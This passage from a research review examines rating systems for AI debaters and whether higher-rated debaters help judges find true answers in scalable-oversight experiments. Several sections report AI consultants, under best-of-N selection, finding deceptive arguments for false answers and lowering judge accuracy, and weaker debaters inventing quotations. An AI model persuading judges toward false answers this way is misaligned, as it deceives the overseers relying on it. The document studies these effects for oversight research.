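We can picture each player's a and b as the coordinates of a point on a plane. The extra term is zero if the two players' points lie in the same direction from the centre. It helps player 1 if player 2's point is up to half a turn anticlockwise from player 1's. If player 2's point is clockwise instead, the term helps player 2. If we space three equally rated debaters evenly around a circle, each has an advantage over the next one anticlockwise. With a radius of 0.99, the formula gives the 70% win rates in the cycle above. Giving each player more pairs of numbers allows the formula to represent more complicated cycles.

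Balduzzi and colleagues tried this on eight Go programs, seven of them versions of AlphaGo. Three of the programs formed a real cycle:

| Contest | Actual win rate of the first program | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo with value network v AlphaGo with policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo with policy network v Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen v AlphaGo with value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

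Elo picked the wrong favourite in two of the three contests, and multidimensional Elo picked the right one in all three. But eight programs make only 28 pairs, and multidimensional Elo uses 24 numbers, although some constraints connect them, so a closer fit was to be expected. A better test is to predict results that were not used to fit the model.

### Transitive but not additive

Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, point out that Elo can misrank players even when there is no cycle. In their example, the best player beats everyone narrowly, while the second-best beats the weakest easily. Suppose A beats both B and C in 55% of contests, and B beats C in 95%. The right order is A, B, C. But B's win rates add up to 140% and A's to 110%, and a maximum-likelihood fit must match these totals. It puts B 77 points above A and predicts that A will win only 39% of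 their contests.

A persuasion rating could go wrong in the same way. A debater that easily beats weak opponents could get a higher rating than one that narrowly beats everybody, including the first debater.

Bertrand and colleagues proposed giving each player a strength u and a consistency v:

log-odds that player 1 beats player 2 = v₁v₂(u₁ − u₂)

A higher v makes a player more likely to beat weaker opponents and to lose to stronger ones. If every v is 1, the model is ordinary Elo. In the example above, strengths of 11.8, 5.9 and 0 and consistencies of 0.034, 1 and 0.5 reproduce all three win rates. A is the strongest, but its low consistency keeps its results close to even against both opponents.

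This *disc rating* is the simplest case of a more general method, which adds more pairs of numbers to represent cycles. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) explains that multidimensional Elo sets the ordinary Elo ratings first and then models the results they don't capture, while the disc method doesn't require the transitive part to match Elo.

Bertrand and colleagues tested these methods by hiding 20% of the results in a table and predicting them from the rest. In artificial games halfway between purely additive and purely cyclic, Elo's typical error was about 19 percentage points. The disc method did little better with one pair of numbers per player, but with two pairs its typical error was about 5 points. Across many real and artificial games, the disc method predicted better on average than multidimensional Elo while using fewer numbers. The gains over Elo were largest in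 games known for cycles, such as a simplified form of poker. When the results were pure noise, extra numbers made the predictions worse.

Bertrand and colleagues also analysed more than 4.7 million online chess games between highly rated players, and 1.7 million games of StarCraft II, a strategy game known for cycles. For pairs of chess players who had met more than 80 times, the fitted scores were fully transitive. StarCraft was largely transitive, but less so than chess, even for pairs who had met more than 200 times. They concluded that real games are generally "transitive, not additive". If that is also true of debates, we can trust the order of the debaters more than the size of the gaps between their ratings.

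### Tests on language models

*Elo Uncovered* (2023), an early study of these problems in language-model evaluation, examined how robust Elo ratings are and recommended ways to use them. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested transitivity on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge model compares two models' responses to the same instruction. For trios of models, they counted the instructions on which the judge's choices formed a cycle.

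With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, cycles occurred on 4% to 8% of instructions, most often when the three models were about equally good. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, they occurred on 21% to 23%, close to the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each comparison, since two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices also depended heavily on the order of the responses, but GPT-4-Turbo produced some cycles even where order made no difference. Xu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4-Turbo's hidden criteria sometimes work like rock-paper-scissors when responses are close in quality.

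Most of these inconsistencies disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over all instructions. They compared 20 models with one another, in both orders, and found no cycles among the models in the averaged results. But the gaps between models did not add exactly. GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, which won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. If the gaps had added exactly, GPT-4-Turbo would have won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%, a difference of about 33 rating points.

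Small errors like this can change a ranking when the models are close. Xu and colleagues ranked the 20 models by their win rates against one fixed opponent, using each model in turn as the opponent. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings. A Bradley–Terry fit to the full table had a rank correlation of 96.4% with human preferences, compared with 95.0% for the usual AlpacaEval ranking.

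Better instructions for the judge did little to reduce cycles. A checklist helped slightly. Asking the judge to reason step by step made it less sensitive to order but produced more cycles. *ELSPR* (2025) instead removes non-transitive preferences from the data used to train judge models.

Elo can predict well even when its assumptions fail. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) found that real games do not follow a Bradley–Terry model with fixed skills, but that Elo and similar ratings still predicted the next game well. They did better than more complex systems in several datasets, including chess, tennis, Go and StarCraft. These findings seem to conflict with those of Bertrand and colleagues, who ran a different test. They used tables of average results, and for human players they kept only pairs who had met many times. When most pairs have met rarely or never, there is little data for estimating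 a flexible model's extra parameters, and a simple model that is slightly wrong may predict better.

These findings may not apply to debate. In AlpacaEval, models write their responses without seeing each other's, but debaters can attack what their opponents have said. This gives one style more chance to counter another, so cycles may be more common in debates.

### What the debate tournament can show

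Khan and colleagues ran only 40 of the 190 possible pairings, so the three debaters all faced each other in only nine of the 1,140 possible trios. None of the nine formed a cycle with any of the three judge models tested. This is weak evidence against cycles, because deciding each pairing by coin toss would produce only about two cycles in nine trios.

The published win rates support a consistent order. With GPT-4-Turbo judging, we can list all 20 debaters so that the higher-listed one won each of the 40 matches played, which means those matches contained no cycles.

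The nine trios also allow a small test of additivity, because in each we can multiply the odds from two matches to predict the third. With GPT-4-Turbo judging, these predictions missed by just under 2 percentage points on average, and by 3.7 at most. Errors of this size could easily be chance. In seven of the nine trios, the actual result was closer to 50% than the prediction, as we would expect if adding two rating gaps slightly overstates the third, but nine overlapping trios are too few to be sure.

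The prediction was also about right for a larger gap. The best-of-32 version of GPT-4-Turbo beat the best-of-8 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo in 82% of contests, compared with the 81% predicted by chaining the results of three other matches.

The main weakness is that debaters mostly met others similar to themselves. In seven of the nine trios, all three debaters were versions of one model, and no trio contained three different models. The seven versions of GPT-4-Turbo met the five versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo in only two of 35 possible pairings. If different models have styles that counter each other, a cycle between them could easily have gone unnoticed.

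A ranking can still be useful when models play few matches. Xu and colleagues tested a similar shortcut, in which each new model plays a few well-chosen opponents, and the resulting ranking agreed with human rankings almost as well as one based on the full set of pairings. This result supports using the order of the models, but it doesn't show that one number per model predicts every pairing.

The close agreement between Elo and TrueSkill in the debate tournament is also weak evidence that these assumptions hold. TrueSkill estimates how uncertain each rating is, but like Elo it represents skill as a single number, so the two systems can agree almost perfectly and both be wrong. For example, given balanced results, both would assign equal ratings to the three debaters in the cycle above.

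### Checks that a rating study should report

A rating model's assumptions need to be tested even when its uncertainty intervals are narrow. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) simulated judges of unequal reliability and fitted a standard model that treated them all as equally reliable. As the number of comparisons grew, the model's 95% intervals contained the true scores less often, because they were narrowing around the wrong values.

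Researchers should publish a full win table, with the number of questions behind each win rate and separate results for true and false answers. A complete table for ten debaters would have taken 45 matches, only five more than the 40 run among 20 debaters. Alternatively, the same number of debates could have covered all 190 pairings of the 20 debaters, with about 61 questions each instead of 291. Each win rate would have been less certain, but all three pairings in every trio would have been tested.

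Anyone with a full table of win rates can count the cycles. Three equally good debaters will appear to form a cycle a quarter of the time, so the count should be compared with the number expected by chance. A cycle is evidence against a single rating when all three win rates are clearly above 50% rather than close to it.

The most direct check is to hide some pairings, fit the ratings to the rest and predict the hidden results. Researchers should hide every contest between the two debaters in a pairing, because otherwise the ratings are fitted partly to that pair's own results. The hidden pairings should also include debaters built from different models and debaters far apart in the standings. If the prediction errors are no larger than chance would produce, one number per debater is enough for those debaters, questions and judges. If they are larger, a disc rating or multidimensional Elo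 may predict better, and researchers can test this on the same hidden pairings.

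## What do human debating competitions show about ratings of arguing skill?

Debating competitions provide thousands of results from people arguing against each other before a judge. Researchers can use these results to test whether arguing skill is steady enough for past results to predict later ones, which is hard to do with 20 AI debaters and 40 matches. The results are much less useful for studying whether skilled debaters lead judges to true answers, because the motions (the statements that teams argue over) rarely have known answers. In a few experiments, however, people have debated questions with an answer key. Researchers have also matched AI models against experienced debaters.

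### Rating student debaters

In American policy debate, teams of two argue over one resolution for a season. The affirmative team proposes a plan that carries out the resolution, and the negative team opposes it. According to the University of Kansas article *Luna Schultz and Rose Larson are top-ranked team in the country*, the national college rankings for autumn 2025 covered 556 teams and 3,770 debates. The top team had 46 wins and 5 losses, winning 12 of its 16 debates against top-ten teams and 34 of 35 against everyone else.

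With 556 teams there are 154,290 possible pairings, so 3,770 debates can cover at most 2.4% of them. Most comparisons between teams therefore depend on chains of results against other opponents, as in the Swiss tournament of AI debaters.

DebateDrills, a coaching company, uses Elo to rate American school debaters. *In-Depth Exploration of the Methodology and Accuracy of DebateDrills's PF Rankings* (Bovenzi, 2021) describes the system for a format called Public Forum. K, which scales the rating change after each debate, is 50 at the most important tournaments and halves with each step down in importance. For another format, Lincoln–Douglas, K is 80. *Expanded Methodology and Accuracy of DebateDrills's LD Rankings* (Bovenzi, 2021) explains that judging tends to be better in that format, so each result is stronger evidence of skill. DebateDrills raised K from 25 in both formats to make the rankings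 respond faster and favour frequent competitors less. Teams also get bonus points for winning knockout rounds, so the ratings are not purely estimates of skill.

British Parliamentary debating puts four teams of two in one room, and the judges rank them from first to fourth. In *Introducing Elo Ratings in British Parliamentary Debating*, Kumar, Goekjian and Coates proposed treating each room as six contests, one for each pair of teams, so a team that finishes third has beaten one team and lost to two. Every speaker starts at 1500, and a team's rating is the average of its two speakers' ratings. A rating can change by at most 32 points per contest (K = 32), so a speaker can gain or lose at most 96 points in one debate.

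In their worked example, a team rated 2000 comes first, ahead of teams rated 2250, 1900 and 1600. Each speaker on the winning team gains about 40 points. The team rated 2250 comes second, but its speakers lose more than 20 points each, because the formula had given them an 81% chance of beating the winners and they gain little from beating two much weaker teams.

Ranking all four teams rules out cycles within a room. If A finishes above B and B finishes above C, then A must finish above C. Six independent contests between pairs of teams could turn out in 64 ways, 40 of which contain a cycle, but a ranking allows only the other 24. Testing transitivity therefore requires comparing results from different rooms. The six results from a ranking also contain less information than six independent contests would, so an analysis that treats them as independent will overstate its precision.

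Kumar and colleagues tried the method on the 2014 European championship, starting every speaker at a rating of 1500. After the nine preliminary rounds, the Elo order was close to the official table, as expected, since both summarise the same results. Sheffield A was 12th at that point but gained 120 points in the knockout rounds to finish first. Kumar and colleagues did not test whether the ratings predicted later debates, and they doubted that one championship was long enough for the ratings to settle.

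### How well do the ratings predict results?

Hanes (2017), in *Introducing the Logit Score*, ranked 510 American college policy debate teams by win percentage over 5,313 preliminary rounds in the 2014–15 season. The higher-ranked team had won 78% of those rounds. Hanes calls this test *retrodiction* because it used the same rounds that produced the rankings.

Testing a ranking on the rounds that produced it makes the ranking look more accurate than it is, because each win also improves the winner's rank. The teams averaged about 21 rounds each. If coin tosses had decided every round, the team with the better final record would still have won about 62% of the time. The actual figure of 78% is well above that, so the teams clearly differed in skill, but the ranking would probably have predicted new rounds less accurately.

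Hanes also fitted a logistic curve, the shape Elo assumes, to predict the chance of winning from the gap in two teams' ranks. Favourites won 74% of rounds when the curve gave them a 65–75% chance, 88% when it gave them 85–95%, and 96% when it gave them 95–100%. This is also a fit in hindsight, but a curve of the wrong shape would probably have missed by more at some of these levels.

The *logit score* is Hanes's attempt to improve on win percentages by using the marks that judges give for speaking. A logistic fit finds the level of opponent that a team is expected to beat half the time. In Hanes's example, a team beats opponents who average 57.6 and 57.8 marks, and loses to opponents who average 57.9 and 59.2. That level comes to 58.14 once the fit includes the team's own marks.

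Ranking teams by logit score matched the results of 78.8% of past rounds, compared with 78.4% for win percentage, which Hanes rightly calls a tie. In the closest rounds, the two rankings favoured the same team only 59% of the time, yet they were about equally accurate. When teams are nearly equal, results are nearly random and often form cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Three of the six possible orders of these teams match two of the three results, so different rankings can be equally accurate. Speaking marks alone did worse than win percentages. In about 6% of rounds, the judge gave the win to the team with the lower speaking marks, so winning depends on more than speaking well.

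*Seven Modest Proposals for Debate Tabulation* (Hanes, 2018) estimates that upsets make up about 20% of results and that luck evens out after 30 to 40 rounds. A tournament has only six to eight preliminary rounds. Hanes gives the example of a team whose chances of winning each of its seven rounds are 90%, 80%, 55%, 50%, 45%, 45% and 10%. On average it would win 3.75 rounds, but it could easily win anywhere from two to six. The college teams in the autumn 2025 rankings averaged fewer than 14 debates each, so luck probably has a large effect on the order of closely ranked teams.

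A fairer test is to forecast debates before they happen. Bovenzi did this and measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, so lower scores are better. Giving a team a 60% chance scores 0.16 if it wins and 0.36 if it loses, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. Over three large Public Forum tournaments, forecasts from the DebateDrills ratings improved on coin tossing by about as much as typical sports forecasts from FiveThirtyEight, the website whose method DebateDrills had adapted. The forecasts were most accurate in knockout rounds, where teams usually had longer records and panels of experienced judges made the decisions.

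### Forecasting online debates

Debate.org was a website where users debated in writing and other users voted. *Measuring Online Debaters' Persuasive Skill from Text over Time* (Luu, Tan and Smith, 2019) found that most voters supported the debater they already agreed with. They therefore counted a vote only if the voter had opposed that debater's position beforehand, and treated the debater with more of these votes as the winner. From 77,595 debates, they kept 4,486 in which both users had completed at least five debates.

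Luu and colleagues calculated each user's Elo rating just before a debate and used it to forecast the winner. They tested the forecasts on debates from 2013 to 2016, fitting their models only to earlier years. They also profiled each user's past writing, using features such as length, emotional words and expressions of uncertainty. These profiles predicted winners at least as well as Elo, and combining the two worked better than Elo alone, so users' past writing contains information about skill that their wins and losses do not.

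The biggest problem was a lack of earlier debates. Debates in which at least one user had no history accounted for 51% of the combined model's errors. Tests on more experienced users gave better results.

Users' skill also changed over time. Among users with at least ten debates, upsets, in which the debater with the lower final rating won, were more common in early debates than in later ones, so final ratings described the early debates less well. Forecasts were also most accurate when recent debates counted most. A person's rating therefore has to be updated as their skill changes.

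Final ratings predicted results much better than the text of the debate did. Luu and colleagues took this as evidence that one debate reveals only part of a user's skill. That is probably true, but final ratings are calculated partly from the same results they are used to predict, which explains some of their accuracy. The test by Hanes has the same problem.

### Does Swiss pairing produce better rankings?

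Debate tournaments usually pair teams with similar records after the first rounds, as Khan and colleagues' Swiss tournament did for AI debaters. *The Swiss Tournament Model* (Hua, 2017) compares this method with random pairing, using results from American school policy debate. Hua fitted Bradley–Terry strengths to 13,310 rounds from the 2009–10 season and 12,915 from the following one. Even with this many rounds, 48 of the 1,424 teams in the first season were not connected to the main group by results, so their strengths could not be compared with those of the rest.

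Hua then used these strengths to simulate each tournament design 500 times. With 64 teams and six rounds, the rank correlation between the teams' true strengths and their final positions was 0.62 for Swiss pairing and 0.65 for random pairing. Hua concluded that Swiss pairing offered little advantage for these teams, although it was better at identifying the top teams when a few teams were much stronger than the rest.

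These comparisons are rough. With random pairing, the best team went unbeaten in 4% of three-round tournaments and 94% of four-round tournaments. An extra round can't make it easier to stay unbeaten, so the jump probably comes from which teams the program happened to draw. The simulations also generate every result from the Bradley–Terry model, so they can't test whether real debates follow that model.

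### Sides, motions and truth

The affirmative side won 52.5% of the 5,313 rounds that Hanes analysed, an imbalance that is unlikely to be due to chance. This is equivalent to a 17-point Elo advantage for arguing the affirmative side. To have an even chance of winning, the negative team had to rank two or three percentiles higher than its opponent.

Some motions are much less balanced. Suppose the affirmative wins 60% of debates between equally skilled teams. A team that argues the affirmative in six of its eight rounds can expect 4.4 wins, compared with four if it has four rounds on each side. Organisers therefore try to have each team argue both sides equally often, for the same reason that Khan and colleagues had AI debaters swap answers.

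A side can have an advantage without being right. On Debate.org, the user who accepted a challenge won nearly 59% of debates, an advantage of about 63 Elo points. That user could be arguing for or against the motion, so the motion's truth can't explain the advantage. Users suggested that it came from having the last word or from choosing which challenges to accept.

Even if one side wins most debates on a motion, we can't infer that it is right. The 2012–13 school resolution in Hua's study was that the US government should substantially increase its investment in transport infrastructure. If the affirmative had won most of those debates, its case might have been better, or only easier to explain to judges.

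Competition results can give a team separate ratings for arguing the affirmative and negative sides, but not for arguing correct and incorrect answers, which are the ratings that predict judge accuracy. A top team can win on either side. Its record doesn't show whether its skill helps true answers more than false ones, so we can't calculate its correct-answer advantage.

### When people debate questions with known answers

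*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used stories of about 5,000 words and questions with one correct and one plausible wrong answer. Fourteen experienced writers read the stories, wrote short arguments for the answers assigned to them and chose up to three supporting quotations. When a judge chose their answer, they earned 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong.

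The 194 judges had 90 seconds to search the story and answer each question. They had the story alone, the story with both sides' quotations, or the story with both quotations and arguments. Quotations improved accuracy, but adding arguments did not improve it further. On about half of the questions, the wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers in earlier tests. Accuracy on these was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. The order was the same on the other questions.

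Ten extra words in an argument made judges about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its answer, although arguments for true answers were not significantly longer than arguments for false ones. A writer could therefore win more often by writing more, without helping judges find the truth.

The writers in that experiment could not reply to each other, and replies are the main reason to expect debate to work. Parrish and colleagues added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They chose the 16 most accurate judges from a pilot, gave them up to five minutes for each judgement and let them abstain. Judges who saw arguments and rebuttals were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, compared with 74.8% and 17.5% for judges who saw neither.

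When a new scoring system gave judges a stronger reason to abstain, they were right 66.7% of the time without arguments and 64.7% with them, and the error rates were almost identical. Neither arguments nor rebuttals had a statistically significant effect. Poor writing doesn't seem to explain the lack of a clear benefit, because reviewers gave a sample of the arguments an average of more than 7 out of 10.

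### More skilled debaters and consultants

Debate worked better in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, where the judges could not read the story at all. The 19 participants, including 12 members of the New York University debate team, acted as both debaters and judges. Judges could ask questions and decide when to stop, but each extra round slightly reduced their score. A consultant could write as much per round as two debaters together. The researchers also had GPT-4 act as debater and consultant, but the judges were always human.

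| Who argued | Debates | Judge accuracy in debate | Consultancies | Judge accuracy in consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 154 | 84% | 96 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 76 | 80% |

When people argued, debate was significantly more accurate than consultancy (p = 0.04). It was also quicker, averaging 2.7 rounds instead of 4. When GPT-4 argued, accuracy did not differ significantly between the two.

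Judges rated the human debaters above GPT-4 for evidence and for responding to their opponents. In the table, replacing GPT-4 with people raised accuracy by 6 percentage points in debate and lowered it by 6 in consultancy. This fits the idea that more skilled arguers make judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy, but the evidence is weak. Even if all the results were independent, the 12-point difference between the two changes would have a standard error of about 8 points, so chance could explain it.

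The consultancy results depended mainly on how well the consultants defended false answers. Human consultants with the false answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 defended false answers so poorly that judges were right more often when it had the false answer (87%) than when it had the true one (74%). The researchers suggest that training GPT-4 to be helpful and honest may have made it a worse liar. If so, the comparison between humans and GPT-4 measures willingness to deceive as well as arguing skill.

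The judges' mistakes also suggest that skill matters differently in the two formats. In 46% of the mistaken verdicts in human debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence well, and a better debater might have avoided this. In 52% of the mistaken verdicts in human consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a consultant defending the false answer, and a better consultant would probably hide it better. These percentages come from only about 25 mistakes in each format. The researchers also acknowledge that a more skilled opponent would defend false answers better in debate, so fixing the honest side's mistakes may raise accuracy less than these figures suggest.

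The results are compatible with those of Parrish and colleagues because the two experiments made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues compared debate with reading quotations and searching the story, which already gave about 75% accuracy. The later experiment compared debate with a single consultant who might be lying, and judges had no access to the story. Debate could be better than relying on that consultant and still be no better than looking at the evidence directly. Longer debates and judges' questions may also have helped, but no experiment here tested them separately.

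None of these experiments calculated ratings. The comparison between people and GPT-4 has only two levels of skill, so it can't show whether accuracy rises steadily as debaters improve.

### AI models against experienced debaters

*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) matched Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, against 20 experienced debaters in 100 six-turn, Oxford-style debates. Five people rated each debate without knowing who had written which side. The model won 51.2% of the time, a lead of only 8 Elo points over its average opponent. The standard error is between 2 and 5 percentage points, depending on how much the five raters agreed, so the model could have been slightly better or slightly worse than its opponents.

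The model ranked 6th of the 21 debaters by average quality score rather than by wins. It generally scored higher than people for clarity, confidence and formality, and about the same for convincingness, evidence and originality. Since the model took part in every debate, no two people debated each other, so the results can't show a cycle or be used to test whether one rating per debater would predict all the pairings.

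In an earlier contest, AI systems debated each other as well as people. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?*, tested Agent4Debate, which divides a debating team's work among four copies of a model that search for evidence, plan, write and review. They collected 200 debates on 66 Chinese motions and rated seven versions of Agent4Debate, built on different 2024 models, along with two simpler AI systems and a group of ten experienced debaters who shared one rating.

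Three experienced judges decided each debate by majority vote. Based on their verdicts, the human group ranked fourth of the ten competitors, with a rating of 1006. The version of Agent4Debate built on Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked first, with 1041. On the usual 400-point scale, that gap gives the Gemini version a 55% chance of beating the human group.

An automatic judge based on GPT-4o-mini ranked the human group ninth, with a rating of 978. In the 30 debates between people and Agent4Debate, human judges gave people 41% of the available points, while the automatic judge gave them only 14%. Part of the reason may be that the automatic judge received software transcripts of people's speeches, which kept verbal tics and added errors, making them worse than what an audience would have heard.

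Some motions concerned matters of fact, but Zhang and colleagues had no answer key for them. They told the human judges only that both sides had an equal burden of proof. A debater who won often would get a high rating in this contest even if the winning side were usually wrong.

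## When only the debaters can read the evidence, do higher-rated debaters lead judges to the right answer?

Khan and colleagues produced the first strong evidence that they do. Among the 20 debaters in their tournament, those with higher ratings led the judge to the true answer more often in self-play. When the judge heard from only one consultant, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate.

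### How the experiment worked

Khan and colleagues took their stories and questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. The stories were science fiction, mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s, and about 7,000 tokens (roughly 5,000 words) long. When the dataset was built, some people answered each question with unlimited reading time and others after 45 seconds with the story. Khan and colleagues kept the questions that every reader with unlimited time got right but most readers with 45 seconds got wrong. From the four possible answers, they kept the correct one and the wrong one that readers had found most tempting, so that each debate had a clear right answer but the debater defending the wrong one still had something to argue.

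In each round, both debaters wrote at the same time. Their instructions were to explain the context in the first round, attack the opponent's argument in the second and answer the opponent's criticisms in the third. They could plan in private notes that the judge never saw.

The researchers told the judge to trust only verified quotations, but with an early version of the instructions, the judge believed quotations marked as unverified just as readily as verified ones. After the researchers rewrote the instructions, marking one side's quotations as unverified made the judge less likely to choose that side.

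In best-of-N sampling, GPT-4-Turbo, the same model as the judge, scored the candidate arguments. Like the judge, it had not read the story. It saw each argument next to a stock reply in which the opponent claimed to be right without giving reasons. The debater then used the argument that led GPT-4-Turbo to assign the highest probability to the debater's answer. Best-of-N therefore selected the arguments most likely to convince this particular judge. For some debaters, another model that had read the story wrote up to 16 criticisms of a draft, and the debater revised it using the most helpful one. This also made debaters more persuasive, but by less than best-of-N did.

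### Judge accuracy with and without debate

Khan and colleagues first compared debate with other ways of helping a judge, using best-of-16 GPT-4-Turbo as the debater and consultant:

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Judge reads the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 93% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | Not tested |

The figures for GPT-4-Turbo come from only 47 questions, so the 76% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison on 400 questions, and debate still beat consultancy with every judge model they tried.

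Khan and colleagues selected the 21 human judges from 30 applicants for agreeing with one another and writing clear explanations, because selecting for accuracy would have required the answer key. People judged significantly more accurately with debate than with consultancy, both when they read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could ask questions along the way (p = 0.048). Asking the debaters questions did not make people more accurate. People also had a good sense of when they were right. They were at least 75% confident in about two-thirds of their rulings on finished debates, and 94% of those rulings were correct.

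The 60% for people without help comes from a separate set of 24 questions, so it is not strictly comparable with the 88%. But accuracy in debates stayed between 86% and 92% across several sets of questions, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the 28-point gap.

Both baselines are weak. A judge with no story and no help can only guess from the wording of the answers. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) explain the problem with consultancy in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. If the consultant argues for the false answer half the time, beating consultancy shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing just the wrong side in half the cases. A judge who can read the story is a more demanding comparison, and debate closed about 60% of the gap between GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy when guessing and its accuracy with the full text.

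### Accuracy rises with the debaters' ratings

In the tournament, debaters won more often when defending the true answer than when defending the false one, and this gap was larger for debaters with higher aggregate ratings.

In the self-play debates, Khan and colleagues found a strong correlation between aggregate rating and judge accuracy. They measured ratings and accuracy on different questions, so peculiarities of one set of questions can't explain the correlation. Accuracy also rose with ratings when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge.

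Better use of quotations may explain this result. Higher-rated debaters used more verified quotations and longer ones, while weaker debaters more often made quotations up. When human judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, the most common cause, accounting for 67% of these mistakes, was that the honest debater had picked poor quotations. Often the debater had missed a passage in the story that plainly settled the question. A more skilled debater would find more of these passages, which helps the honest side more because no such passage supports the false answer.

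Longer debates did not help in the same way. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo stayed accurate in debates of up to six rounds, but GPT-3.5-Turbo became much less accurate after the second round. This is some evidence against the theory that debate works because opponents expose each other's lies, since later rounds give them more chances to do so. It fits better with the idea that judges mainly benefit from seeing the best quotations from each side, which can happen in the first round.

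### Why more persuasive consultants make judges less accurate

Khan and colleagues also used best-of-N to make consultants more persuasive. As N increased, the consultants improved more at defending false answers than true ones, and the judge's accuracy fell. The researchers suggest that training models to be helpful and honest had already made them good at defending the truth and poor at defending falsehoods, and that sampling many arguments gave them a chance to find deceptive ones they would rarely have written at the first attempt.

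Part of this result is arithmetic. Let T be the share of consultancies that the consultant wins with the true answer, and F the share that it wins with the false one. Its overall win rate W is (T + F)/2. The judge is right whenever the consultant wins with the true answer or loses with the false one, so:

judge accuracy = (T + 1 − F)/2 = ½ + T − W

Since T is at most 1, accuracy is at most 1.5 − W. A consultant that wins 80% of the time limits the judge to 70% accuracy, one that wins 90% limits it to 60%, and one that always wins limits it to 50%, the same as guessing. Once a consultant almost always wins with the true answer, it can win more only by convincing the judge of false answers more often.

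When Khan and colleagues fitted a line to their results, they added an artificial point at the end of this range, with a 100% win rate and 50% accuracy. The point is correct by definition, but it isn't an observation, so it shouldn't count as evidence that accuracy falls with persuasiveness. The evidence is that accuracy with the measured consultants fell as N increased.

Debate has no such limit, because each debater's win is the other's loss. The opponent also seems to matter in practice. Among 16 arguments for the same answer, the scoring model's scores varied more when the answer was false, so choosing the best of the 16 could help the false side more. It did in consultancy, but in debate the true side gained more, probably because the judge also saw the true side's evidence and criticisms.

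### Quotations matter more than arguments

Khan and colleagues tested the role of evidence by running debates and consultancies in which the model could only quote the story, only argue in its own words, or do both, as in the usual form. GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, and the debaters and consultants were best-of-16 versions of the same model.

The judge was least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotations alone. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered accuracy in both debate and consultancy because it let the side with the false answer explain the evidence away. The researchers kept the arguments in their main experiment because people find them more natural to read and real uses of debate would probably include them.

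The result resembles what Parrish and colleagues found with human writers, whose quotations helped judges but whose arguments added nothing. More persuasive debaters did make judges more accurate, but this seems to be largely because they were better at finding and presenting evidence that the judge could trust. Eloquence without evidence would probably not have had the same effect.

Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply only where debaters can show the judge verified evidence. Otherwise, a debater defending the false answer could invent a story in which that answer is true, and a judge who hasn't read the real story couldn't find out. Outside fiction, trusted documents or experimental data could replace the story as evidence. But much of a model's knowledge comes from its training, and the model can't always point to a source for it. The test without quotations used debaters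 of only one strength, so it doesn't show whether accuracy would still rise with ratings if debaters had no verified quotations.

### Persuasion or general ability?

Khan and colleagues' finding can support two claims. The first is a prediction that, among several debaters, the higher-rated ones will usually lead to more accurate judges. The second is a causal claim that making a particular debater more persuasive will make its judge more accurate. Developers who want to improve debaters without an answer key need the causal claim to be true.

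General ability could produce the correlation without making the causal claim true. A more capable model understands the story better, so it may win more debates and also give the judge better evidence. Khan and colleagues found that the underlying model was the strongest indicator of how persuasive a debater was. We can estimate how much it mattered by chaining the published win rates from matches that GPT-4-Turbo judged:

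| Model | Lead of the plain version over plain GPT-3.5-Turbo | Gain from best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | about 340 points | about 75 points |
| Claude 2.1 | about 285 points | about 115 points |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0 | about 195 points |

These figures are rough, because different chains of matches give estimates up to about 40 points apart. Even so, the gaps between GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other two models are larger than any gain from best-of-16. GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 attempts at each argument was still weaker than either of the other models with one attempt.

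Suppose that persuasion has no effect of its own. Three models differ in general ability, and each enters the tournament in three versions:

| Model | Ratings of its three versions | Judge accuracy with every version |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | −150, −100, −50 | 62% |
| Medium | 0, 50, 100 | 68% |
| Strong | 150, 200, 250 | 74% |

Making any of these models more persuasive does not improve the judge's accuracy, yet the correlation between rating and accuracy across all nine debaters is 0.95. A strong correlation across different models can therefore occur even when persuasiveness has no causal effect on accuracy.

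One can tell the difference by comparing versions of the same model. Khan and colleagues plotted the best-of-N versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo without the GPT-3.5-Turbo debaters, and found that accuracy rose as best-of-N made the debaters more persuasive. This is better evidence for the causal claim than the correlation across all 20 debaters, although it comes from only two models.

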